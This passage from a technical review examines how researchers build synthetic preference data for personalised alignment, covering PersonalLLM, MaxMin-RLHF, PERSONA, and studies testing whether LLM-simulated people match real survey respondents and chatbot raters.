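PersonalLLM, which Zollo and colleagues published in 2024, uses reward models in place of instructions. Each prompt has eight responses from strong language models, and several existing reward models score each response. Zhao and colleagues count ten reward models. Dong and colleagues count eight, and treat each of them as one user in their experiments. A simulated user is a list of weights, one per reward model, that add up to 1:

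user's score for a response = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₀ × score₁₀

The response with the highest total is labeled preferred, and the one with the lowest is labeled rejected. An invented example with three reward models and three responses shows how two users can end up with opposite preferences.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | User with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | User with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
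|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 1 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

The first user prefers A and rejects C, and the second does the reverse. Using only these extremes, without B, removes the close calls, on which real annotators waver most.

This formula lets users differ gradually, which the criterion-based methods don't allow, but whether they do depends on how the researcher draws the weights. Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 users with weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that add up to 1, and set its concentration parameter to 0.001 to make preferences more lopsided. At that value, the squares of a user's ten weights add up to 0.99 on average, compared with exactly 1 if a single reward model had all the weight. The 100 users are therefore close to ten users, each copied about ten times.

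The simulated users in PersonalLLM disagree because they are reward models trained on different data with different methods. Dong and colleagues found that one of them matched the majority's choice only 33% of the time, and they interpreted this as a clear minority viewpoint. That viewpoint belongs to a reward model that often disagrees with seven others, and nobody has shown that any group of people shares it.

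### Drawing users and items from a distribution

Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation without text. It follows the ideal point model, a psychological theory of choice in which every person and every item has a position in the same space, and people prefer the nearer of two items. They drew the items from a 16-dimensional normal distribution, and drew two to four "prototype" users in the same way, at least a minimum distance apart. They then created 50 users per prototype. In one version, each user has exactly the same position as a prototype, and in the other, each user is a blend of several prototypes.

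In two dimensions, suppose item A is at (0.3, 0.6) and item B at (−0.4, 0.1).

| User's position | Distance to A | Distance to B | Preferred item |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.91 | A |
| (−0.6, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.28 | B |

(The actual simulation first passes all positions through a random linear map, which the example leaves out.)

The squared distance between an item x and a user a is |x|² − 2a·x + |a|². The last term cancels when a user compares two items. The first term doesn't depend on the user, so all users share a preference for items near the centre, and they disagree only because of the middle term. By a rough calculation for 16 dimensions, two users with unrelated positions would agree on about 61% of pairs. This level of agreement follows from using distance to decide preferences, not from a choice about how much people share.

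The simulation lets Chen and colleagues test whether their method recovers the true number of prototypes, which would be impossible with real annotators. They also tested it on Pick-a-Filter, a semi-synthetic dataset they made by adding colour filters to Pick-a-Pic images, with two groups of users who preferred different filters. The mixture ratio controls how many pairs have filters, and so how strongly the groups conflict.

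### What a single reward model costs each group

In MaxMin-RLHF, one of the best-known uses of such groups, Chakraborty and colleagues present an impossibility result and a remedy. The theorem applies to any population whose groups differ, but the experiments use groups that the researchers built.

#### The theorem

The theorem starts from pooled training, in which a single reward model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues then prove that the further a group's choices lie from everyone else's, and the smaller its share, the further the pooled reward model must be from the one that fits the group. Finally they carry the difference over to the language model. They define the alignment gap as the value, by the group's own reward, of the best model for that group minus the value of the model trained on the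 pooled reward, with the usual penalty for drift subtracted from both. Their bound is

alignment gap ≥ λ / (64 β² L) × ε (1 − η) / D²

Here η is the group's share, and ε is how much further its choices are from those of some comparison group than any other group's choices are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them, from 0 (identical choices) to 1 (always opposite). β is the drift penalty's strength. D, λ and L are constants that describe the features the reward model uses and how small a probability the language model can give to a response.

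The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that the data is unlimited, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that no response has a probability near zero. It also assumes that one group is clearly the most distant.

The exact size of the bound is unreliable. The proof squares an earlier bound, which should give ε²(1 − η)², but the published formula leaves out the square and so gives a larger gap than the argument supports. The proof also drops a normalising term. Despite both problems, there is still a gap, for a simpler reason. If a group's probability of choosing A over B differs from the pooled probability, its reward difference between A and B also differs from the pooled one. The best language model for that group therefore gives A and B different odds than the pooled model does. Since the drift penalty makes the best model unique, the pooled model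 must be worse for that group.

The gap equals exactly β × KL(pooled model, group's best model). In the mourners example, suppose the secular 60% now pick the secular reply nine times in ten, and the religious 40% pick the religious reply nine times in ten. The reference model gives each reply half the time, and β is 1. Across both groups, people pick the secular reply 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time, so the pooled model gives it 58% of the time. The table gives each model's score on each group's own reward, minus the drift penalty.

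| Language model | Secular group | Religious group |
|---|---|---|
| The best one for that group | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 1.26 | 0.91 |
| Max-min | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Both groups lose from pooling, and the religious group loses twice as much (0.70 against 0.35). If its share fell from 40% to 10%, its loss would rise to 1.44.

#### The max-min remedy

The bottom row shows the remedy proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues. They borrow the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society should raise the welfare of its worst-off members as far as possible. They learn one reward model per group and train a single language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' scores. At each step, the algorithm finds the group that the current model serves worst and updates the model to increase that group's reward.

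The method alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts her choices and retraining each reward model on the choices of its assigned users. It doesn't require group labels, but the researcher must set the number of groups beforehand and know which choices came from the same user.

In the example, the max-min model gives each reply half the time. It would do the same if the religious group were 1% of users, because the rule doesn't depend on each group's share. If the religious group were 10% of users, this would lower the secular group's score from 1.58 to 1.10. The theorem doesn't address whether that is fair. The max-min model also gives both groups much lower scores than each could have had. The "impossibility" therefore isn't limited to single reward models, since any language model that answers both groups the same way will disappoint at least one of them.

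#### The experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue movie reviews. They assigned 80% of the preference data to a group that wanted positive reviews, as scored by a sentiment classifier, and 20% to a group that wanted short ones. Training with one reward model produced reviews that were positive but long, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

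This is a demanding test of whether a method notices the minority, but an easy test of whether it can then satisfy both groups. The majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about sentiment, so a single model could please both by writing short, positive reviews. The mourners are harder to satisfy together, because a reply that says the dead live on will not suit someone who believes this is false.

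A larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model and the six P-SOUPS instructions. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. A single reward model was trained on mixtures of data from the schoolchild and PhD groups, then tested on how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
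|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Accuracy for the minority falls below one half once the majority is twice as large, as one would expect from the theorem. In the first row, the two groups' accuracies add up to 137%. If the groups always chose opposite responses, the sum would be 100%, because any single model that was right about one group would be wrong about the other. Assuming that both groups judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them. GPT-4 probably chose the same response under both instructions when that response was clearly better.

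In the final test, GPT-4 judged the trained language models against the original Tulu 2 on 50 questions. The table shows how often each minority group's judge preferred the trained model.

| Minority group | Max-min training | One reward model, 10 to 1 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| PhD level | 60.0% | 45.1% |
| Very informative | 56.0% | 46.0% |
| Unfriendly | 55.6% | 45.0% |

The majority groups did about as well under max-min training as under the 10 to 1 mixture, or slightly better. With 50 questions, each rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so no single comparison is strong evidence, though all three agree. The max-min model also beat the original 57.8% of the time for the group that wants friendly responses and 55.6% of the time for the group that wants unfriendly ones. A response to a given question can't be both friendlier and less friendly than another, so either those figures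 are partly noise or the judge was also rewarding something that both groups like.

The theorem holds for any groups that meet its premises, but it doesn't establish how much people's preferences differ. In the experiments, preferences differ because the researchers wrote the differences into the instructions. To find out how much the users of a real chatbot lose under a single reward model, someone would have to measure ε and η on those users' choices.

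### What the experimenter decides

Whoever builds a synthetic dataset settles several things that a researcher with real annotators has to discover.

| Dataset or experiment | What determines a choice | Kinds of user | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF split | Which instruction the human annotator had | 2 | Set by how many pairs the researcher takes from each part |
| UF-P, as Choi and colleagues use it | The higher score on one attribute | 2 or 4 | Equal |
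| P-SOUPS instructions, as Chakraborty and colleagues use them | GPT-4 with one instruction | 2 at a time | From 1 to 1 up to 10 to 1 |
| DSP, as Zhao and colleagues use it | The user's favourite style | 5 | 60%, 25%, 5%, 5%, 5% |
| PersonalLLM, as Zhao and colleagues use it | A weighted sum of ten scores | In effect about 10 | Random, with the 15% most unusual users called the minority |
| PAL's simulation | Distance | 2 to 4 prototypes | Equal in the unblended version |

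The share of users assigned each preference has a large effect on results. Zhao and colleagues study whether personalised reward models neglect users with rare preferences, so they made some preferences rare. In DSP, 60% of users prefer an academic style, 25% a business style, and 5% each the entertainment, literature and ordinary styles. Among pairs that contain an academic and a literary response, the academic one wins 12 times out of 13, because twelve times as many users prefer it. A reward model that receives no information about the user will learn to rank the academic style first, the business style second and the other three below.

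A model that uses this ranking is always right about academic users and right about business users 75% of the time. The three small groups' styles rank last, so it is right about those groups 50%, 25% and 0% of the time, or 25% on average. Zhao and colleagues measured 31% for a standard reward model. If they had given all five styles equal shares, any fixed ranking would have been right half the time on average, and no group would have been a minority. The experiment can show whether a method corrects this neglect of small groups, but not how much neglect there is outside the experiment, because the 5% and 60% shares don't come from any survey.

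The designer also sets how strongly users' preferences conflict. Dong and colleagues compared their two synthetic datasets with the choices five real annotators made between Reddit summaries.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% depart from the majority | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
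| Reddit summaries | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

P-SOUPS has hardly any majority preference. Dong and colleagues call its near-universal disagreement an artefact of the design and warn that results on it may not generalise. They think PersonalLLM is closer to the natural spread of preferences, though a large group dissents on fewer of its pairs than in the real data.

Perfect consistency is harder to notice because it comes automatically with the rule. A formula gives the same answer however often it runs, though GPT-4 following an instruction may waver a little. This makes it much easier to identify a user's type. In UF-P-2, one pair on which the helpfulness and honesty types disagree is enough. If a person instead followed her leaning 80% of the time, a single choice would mislead the researcher one time in five, and it would take nine choices for the majority to be right 98% of the time.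 A method that needs only a few choices per user on synthetic data may therefore need many more from people. Dong and colleagues, among others, have collected evidence on whether methods that do well on these datasets keep their lead on real choices.

### Whether these are conflicts of values

Most of the constructed conflicts reflect differences in style or background knowledge rather than values. In P-SOUPS, the concise and informative preferences differ in length, the friendly and unfriendly ones in tone, and the two expertise levels in what the reader already knows. A retired physicist may want an answer written for a schoolchild when she asks about inheritance law and one written for a PhD student when she asks about superconductors, though her values are the same in both cases.

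Splitting users by helpfulness and harmlessness comes closer to a real disagreement over values. People do disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to get into a wireless network, and the disagreement involves values such as how far to trust adults with information and how much weight to give the neighbour who might be harmed. But the split implies users who care about only one of the two, and almost everyone cares about both. A user who cared only about harmlessness would want the chatbot to refuse to give a soup recipe that involved a sharp knife. Real people weigh the two differently, so most would agree about the soup but disagree about the network. UF-P has the same problem with honesty and helpfulness. Its users each care about only one, so they disagree about the houseplant, although most plant owners would want some of both.

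The designers chose these conflicts partly on principle and partly for experimental control. Poddar and colleagues introduce their work with the social, moral and political values that a small set of researchers can't represent, then illustrate the problem with users who want detailed responses and users who want concise ones. They object that standard reward models treat all disagreement as noise, and that objection applies to preferences about length as much as to preferences about religion. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise open with race, ethnicity, age and gender as sources of different preferences, then test on sentiment and length, which they describe as a controlled evaluation. A program can count words and a classifier can score sentiment, so they could measure exactly what each group lost. There is no formula for how well a reply respects someone's faith.

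Chen and colleagues object to designers deciding in advance which dimensions matter, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because human preferences are more complicated than that. Their method is meant to find the dimensions in people's choices. But their language test also used categories written beforehand. Each simulated user had one interest, such as art, literature or mathematics, and agreed with every statement on the list for that interest. One person can care about all of these, so the users' preferences conflict only because each was assigned a single interest. Chen and colleagues had to assign users to groups in advance to check whether the method found those groups.

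## Asking language models to answer as imagined people

A simulated user built by rule or formula usually has one preference, such as for honesty or rhyming verse. To simulate fuller characters, researchers give a language model a persona, which is a written description of an imagined person, and have it answer as that person. The model infers the person's preferences from details such as age, faith and job, so the researcher doesn't have to choose them. This makes it possible to produce disagreement about religion and politics as well as style. But the inferred preferences are guesses about what that kind of person would want, and they can be wrong.

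### How PERSONA builds a person

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 personas and 317,200 preference pairs for *PERSONA*. They started from individual respondents' answers to the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Individual answers show which traits occur together in the same person. Ordinary census tables give the number of Americans who are retired and the number born in the Philippines, but seldom the number who are both and have a high income.

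The attributes that Castricato and colleagues sampled from these files rarely contradict one another. A GPT-4 check for inconsistencies then removed about 8.5% of the profiles. The researchers drew scores for five personality traits from the published probabilities of a standard questionnaire, and picked core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had written. GPT-4 filled in open-ended entries such as lifestyle. A profile can have up to 33 attributes.

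One of the two complete profiles they publish describes a 73-year-old woman.

| Likely origin | Entries in her profile |
|---|---|
| Census survey | Born in the Philippines, naturalised citizen, bachelor's degree, retired, married, income of $178,900 |
| Personality probabilities | Extremely high openness and extraversion, low conscientiousness and agreeableness, extremely low neuroticism |
| The researchers' list or GPT-4 | Enjoys gardening, gestures while speaking, active and outdoorsy |
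| Some step after the census survey | Liberal, Democrat, "Other Christian" |

The American Community Survey doesn't ask about politics or religion, so Castricato and colleagues must have added the last row later. The entries in that row are the most likely to affect her choices when values conflict. The census files can show how many Americans share her age, birthplace and income, but not how such people vote or worship.

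### From a profile to a preference

The prompts come from PRISM's 8,011 conversations. Castricato and colleagues dropped any opening prompt that lacked a question mark or had fewer than five words, then used GPT-4 to select from the rest those controversial enough to divide people. That left 3,868 prompts, 3,000 of them for training.

They then matched prompts to personas at random. In PRISM, people chose their own subjects, so a model trained on it might learn which kind of person tends to raise a subject and adopt that person's opinion. Random matching prevents this, but it gives personas questions they would never ask. The second published profile, for example, is a ten-year-old in third grade whose political views are listed as "Too young to have political views", and she is as likely as any other persona to get a question about abortion.

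For example, the 73-year-old might be matched with "Does God exist?", a question that several PRISM participants asked. The answers in this example are invented, but the steps are the ones used to build the dataset.

1. GPT-4 answers without seeing her profile. It sets out arguments for and against and says that belief is a personal matter. Castricato and colleagues treat this default answer as the one suited to a "representative" user.
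2. GPT-4 reads her profile, imagines being her, and writes a critique of the default answer, quoting the details that bear on it. It might note that she is a Christian and that the answer is dry.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer to fit the critique, without mentioning her attributes. The new version might dwell on the sense of purpose that many people find in faith.
4. The dataset records the rewritten answer as preferred and the default as rejected.

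Step 4 involves no comparison, because Castricato and colleagues assume that a persona always prefers the rewritten answer. But the profile doesn't determine which answer the persona would prefer. A woman with extremely high openness who is content to disagree with people might prefer the fuller account of both sides.

Each persona yields 200 pairs this way, from 150 training prompts and 50 held-out ones. The default answer loses in every pair, whereas the Americans in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' survey chose the default 61% of the time over three value-laden alternatives. Those alternatives weren't written for the individual respondent, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a dataset in which the default never wins can't represent a person who is happy with it. Personas also don't disagree about any given pair, since each judges only answers rewritten for her. Disagreement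 appears only if a researcher pairs one persona's rewritten answer with another's.

The instructions given to GPT-4 cause a more serious problem. The critique prompt includes the sentence "The demographic prefers short answers" for every persona, and the rewrite prompt includes "Make sure your response has less tokens than the original completion." (Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes.) If GPT-4 followed these instructions, the preferred answer is the shorter one in almost every pair, for all 1,586 personas. A reward model could then predict the choices by counting words, without learning anything about who prefers what. Real PRISM participants tended to give higher scores to longer replies.

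### What PERSONA's checks measured

Castricato and colleagues report that their assumption about the rewritten answers holds 96% of the time. They tested it by asking GPT-4 to choose between the two answers while playing the persona. GPT-4 had also made the original guess about what the persona wanted, so the result shows that it reads a profile in much the same way twice. If the 4% rate of disagreement holds across the whole dataset, GPT-4 would reverse the labels of about 12,700 pairs.

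The researchers also tested whether one attribute dominates the rest. For each attribute, they made 40 personas with three other attributes, made copies with that attribute added, and compared the two sets' choices on 20 questions. No attribute had an overwhelming effect. The test involved no real people, so it is evidence only about what influences the role-playing model.

Only the last check involved people. Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 participants through Prolific and showed each of them one of 20 personas, with four people per persona. Participants answered ten questions by choosing the response that someone with the listed attributes would prefer, ignoring their own preferences as instructed. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of several models. For GPT-4, they report a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If both responses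 were chosen about equally often, that corresponds to matching the majority on about eight or nine of the ten questions. They are inconsistent about how the other models compare, praising GPT-4's agreement with people and then ranking it below two open models, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large.

This study shows that people and models draw similar conclusions from the same description. If a student and GPT-4 are both told that a woman is 73 and Christian, they will probably both predict that she would choose the more religious answer. They would still agree even if this were a stereotype and most such women would choose the other answer. To test whether the personas' preferences are accurate, researchers would have to recruit people who fit the descriptions and ask them what they prefer.

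Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback may not mimic real preferences, and that rewriting answers from a critique may miss some of how people decide. All the personas are American. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 plays them well partly because Americans are over-represented in the text models learn from, and they warn that GPT-4 may do worse for marginalised groups. They also mention the risk of perpetuating stereotypes.

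### Larger collections of personas

Personas are easy to produce, and collections have grown accordingly. Researchers at Tencent released PersonaHub in 2024 and report that it contains a billion short descriptions, which language models derived from web pages. *PLURAL* uses it as a point of comparison. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million personas with 36 fields each, calibrated to household surveys. Such calibration can make each type of household as common as it is in reality, but it doesn't show that a model given a household's description will answer as that household would.

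Checks on preferences generated from such collections resemble PERSONA's. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), five raters reviewed 600 generated preferences, each shown with its persona and situation. Average ratings on five-point scales were 4.00 for realism and 3.88 for fit with the profile. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), annotators likewise judge how well a simulated user's feedback matches the profile shown. Raters could find a preference plausible for the person described even if few such people have it.

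*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) recommends building personas from records of what people have done, then checking how well the personas represent the population the records came from. Its results suggest that demographic details help match personas to groups, but may encourage shallow profiles when written into the personas themselves.

### Evidence that simulated people match real ones

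The case for personas comes mostly from surveys, where researchers can compare a simulated respondent with the person it imitates.

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "silicon samples" for survey respondents simulated by a language model. The researchers took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey, and wrote a short first-person backstory for each. It covered race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and whether the person discussed politics. In two of the three election years, it also covered state of residence and feelings about the flag. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for...". Its completions matched the respondents' reported votes as follows.

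| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 result. But the backstory states the respondent's party, and most strong Republicans vote for the Republican. Agreement is high when the backstory nearly contains the answer and close to chance otherwise. Argyle and colleagues observe that political scientists also find independents hard to predict.

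In another study, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict each of twelve survey answers from the other eleven, and the associations between answers were very close in strength to those in the human data. Their claim is about groups, and they didn't check whether GPT-3's answers matched those of individual respondents, writing that they didn't expect an exact match.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and views on society. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 survey questions from different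 kinds of information about them.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The participant's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

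Demographic details closed only about 5% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching the participant's own consistency, while the interview and survey together closed two thirds of it. Most synthetic preference data relies on descriptions like those in the second and third rows. PERSONA's profiles list more attributes than a demographic prompt does, but their opinions don't come from real people with those attributes.

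Researchers often quote the finding, from an earlier version of the study, that simulated people are 85% as accurate as people reproducing their own answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives a figure of about 70% for simulations based on demographic descriptions. These ratios look better than they are, because giving everybody the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure in the current data (59.3 ÷ 79.5).

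Interviews improved predictions of attitudes and personality but not of behaviour. In five economic games with real money at stake, no simulation predicted participants' choices more accurately than the sample average did. The simulated players chose the highest-earning move more often than people did.

### Three ways a simulation can be wrong

Suppose five people rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that grown children should take in a parent who can no longer live alone. The table shows their answers and four invented simulations of those answers.

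| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 50 | |
| Wrong average | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Too little spread | 44 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 13 |
| Right spread, wrong people | 40 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 24 |
| Same answer for everyone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 16 |

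The fourth row has exactly the right average and the right spread but the largest error, because the strong opinions belong to the wrong people. The last row has a smaller error even though its answers don't depend on who the person is. A small error is therefore poor evidence that a simulation has captured individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about predicting people's personality scores from their writing, because many models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

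Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that 35 of 52 published empirical papers that relied on simulated respondents had checked only averages. They then rescored four public sets of predictions. They compared each model with a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of other participants' answers, and measured how much of the difference between people the model explained.

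| Source of the answers | Model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer | Spread compared with people's | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies of people surveyed before | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 63% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, a long survey in four waves | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 58% | 5.3% |
| 40 social science experiments | A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 49% | 1.8% |
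| Argyle and colleagues' election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 99% | 10.8% |

Accuracy is on a scale of 0 to 100, and its definition differs between rows. In all four, the average answer beats the model.

#### Wrong averages

GPT-3 put Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2020 at 47%, while the figure among the survey's respondents was 41%. Claude Opus 5.5 still gets averages wrong when it is given only demographic details. In Park and colleagues' data, its average answer to a question was typically off by 0.31 standard deviations, and also giving it interviews and survey answers halved the error.

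Newer models estimate the distribution of a group's answers fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, given a few examples, put about 6% of a group's answers on the wrong option. They predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly in 83% and 81% of cases, respectively, where a model that predicts no difference would score 50%. But most groups answer much like the country as a whole. On a separate set of questions, a small model trained to make these estimates misplaced 4.5% of answers, while using the national figure for every group misplaced only 5.6%.

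Simulated country averages correlate better with real ones when the model is told which country it is simulating. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation from −0.03 to 0.52, with large variation between questions.

A wrong average is the easiest error to correct in simulated answers. If a real survey included the same question, researchers can adjust the simulated answers to match its results. But no such survey exists for most choices between chatbot replies.

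#### Too little spread

Simulated people often give more similar answers than real people do. In three of the four sources in Ahn and colleagues' table, the spread of simulated answers was between half and two thirds of the human spread. Claude Opus 5.5's answers had 70% of the human standard deviation when it was given only demographic details, and 87% with interviews and surveys.

This older finding still holds for recent models, though it never held for all of them. GPT-3's answers to the election survey varied almost exactly as much as people's. Park and colleagues also found little compression when they gave demographic details to GPT-4o, which is older than Opus 5.5. So researchers can't assume that a newer model will represent minorities better. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's simulated samples still differed meaningfully from human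 ones, whether the model answered quickly or by a slower method.

#### The right spread for the wrong reasons

The spread of GPT-3's answers to the election survey was 99% of the human spread, but the answers explained only 10.8% of the differences between individuals. A simulation can therefore reproduce how much people disagree without accurately predicting each person's answers. GPT-3's result was the best of the four, probably because the questions were political and the backstories included party and ideology.

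Some of what the models fail to predict is noise. Ahn and colleagues separated this noise from stable differences using Twin-2K-500, whose participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation between people's answers to a question was stable, and the model explained only 5.3%. The stable part consisted mostly of reactions to particular questions, such as disliking one policy more than most people do, rather than a general habit of giving high or low ratings. A participant's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of these specific reactions, compared with about 10% for the model.

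Longer descriptions helped only a little. In the 18 new studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of individual differences with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic details, and 4.4% with everything recorded about the person in earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. These results agree with an earlier finding by Hu and Collier, cited by Ahn and colleagues, that persona variables explain less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on many tasks. Personas do carry some information about values. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about which policies participants supported, the model's predictions of specific reactions accounted for 13.4% of the variation between people, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions about other subjects.

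Training a model on real answers can widen the spread of its answers but make its individual predictions worse. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, its spread in the new studies rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of variation it explained through specific reactions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. Its averages also became less accurate, so judging by spread alone would have favored the worse simulation.

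Park and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. An open model trained on other participants' interviews and answers reached 75.2% accuracy, higher than Opus 5.5's. The two results differ partly because Park and colleagues trained the model on answers to the same questions they tested. In the social science experiments, fine-tuning improved predictions for studies used in training but made little or no difference for unseen studies. Generating synthetic preference data is more like predicting unseen studies, since its purpose is to supply choices that no real person has made.

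Simulated answers also follow people's politics too closely. In Park and colleagues' human data, the typical correlation between an attitude and general ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 in simulations based on demographic details and 0.38 in those that used interviews and surveys. Many real people hold a mix of liberal and conservative opinions, but simulated people seldom do.

Even when Opus 5.5 was given a participant's own written description of themselves, its answers agreed more with a prediction based on age, race, gender, ideology and party than with the participant's real answers, by about 16 percentage points. When it was given the participant's interview and survey answers, it agreed more with the participant than with that prediction, by about 4 points. Demographic simulations were even less individual. They matched the answers of a simulation given no information about the person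 75% of the time, and the person's own answers only 61% of the time.

For the mourners, this failure would mean that 40% of the simulated users choose the religious reply, as in reality, but that those users are the old and conservative ones. A model trained on the simulated choices would offer prayers to elderly atheists and secular advice to devout students. Its developers would see the correct 60/40 split and a clear pattern by age, and might take the pattern as a sign that personalisation was working.

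### Simulated users choosing between chatbots

Survey answers are only indirect evidence about choices between responses. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real people on those choices directly. In September 2025, 530 of PRISM's participants returned. Each talked to the same four chatbots in four conversations on different themes and ranked the chatbots after each conversation. GPT-4o then played each participant, using the demographic details, rules for AI behaviour and description of personal values that the participant had given in 2023. Of the participants, 92% agreed that their rules from 2023 still reflected what they wanted.

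In one version of the simulation, GPT-4o read the participant's own conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it also held the conversations.

| How the favourite of the four chatbots was predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o holds its own conversations as the participant | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o reads the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own numerical ratings of the chatbots | 68.8% |

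The last row compares a person's ratings with the ranking they made in the same sitting, so it measures consistency unaffected by changes of mind over time. The simulations score far below it.

The simulations did much better at reproducing the overall order of the chatbots. Scores estimated from simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.98 or more, but this correlation is based on only four chatbots, and the version given the real conversations reversed the top two. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an overall ranking. GPT-4o and the participants also both favoured longer, more specific and more flattering replies, which would make their rankings more similar regardless of how well the simulation captured anyone's values.

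The order in which the chatbots appeared affected GPT-4o far more than it affected people. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while people ranked the chatbot in each position best 23% to 29% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order, so this bias cancelled out in the averages. In a preference dataset, it would remain in the individual pairs and be recorded as a preference that nobody has.

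The simulated users were also more alike than the real ones, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, the theme closest to the mourners' request. They raised familiar policy questions such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real participants brought up abortion, immigration to Britain and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Kirk, Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training that discourages models from starting such conversations. The simulated users repeated details from their profiles, agreed readily with the chatbot and wrote in polished prose.

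GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by 2026, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues say their results show the limits of a common and fairly simple method, which more advanced simulators may exceed. They also cite earlier work by Dong and others in which language models agreed less with people when judging on a particular person's behalf. No one has yet repeated the PRISM-X comparison with a model such as Opus 5.5, or with interviews instead of profiles.

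Interviews might be a practical way to simulate people's preferences. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of the interview simulations fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so about 24 minutes of interview gave most of the benefit. A simulation based on a short interview could judge thousands of pairs of chatbot replies, far more than a typical PRISM participant did. But Park and colleagues tested theirs only on Americans, in English, and never on a choice between two chatbot replies.

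## Turning value surveys into preference pairs

In Park and colleagues' study, simulations matched real people more closely when the model had seen those people's survey answers. Social scientists have collected such answers from representative samples in dozens of countries, including many where Prolific has hardly any workers. Several research groups have therefore used value surveys to generate synthetic preference data. A language model writes a prompt and responses based on a real person's survey answer, and that answer determines which response the person is taken to prefer.

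### The surveys

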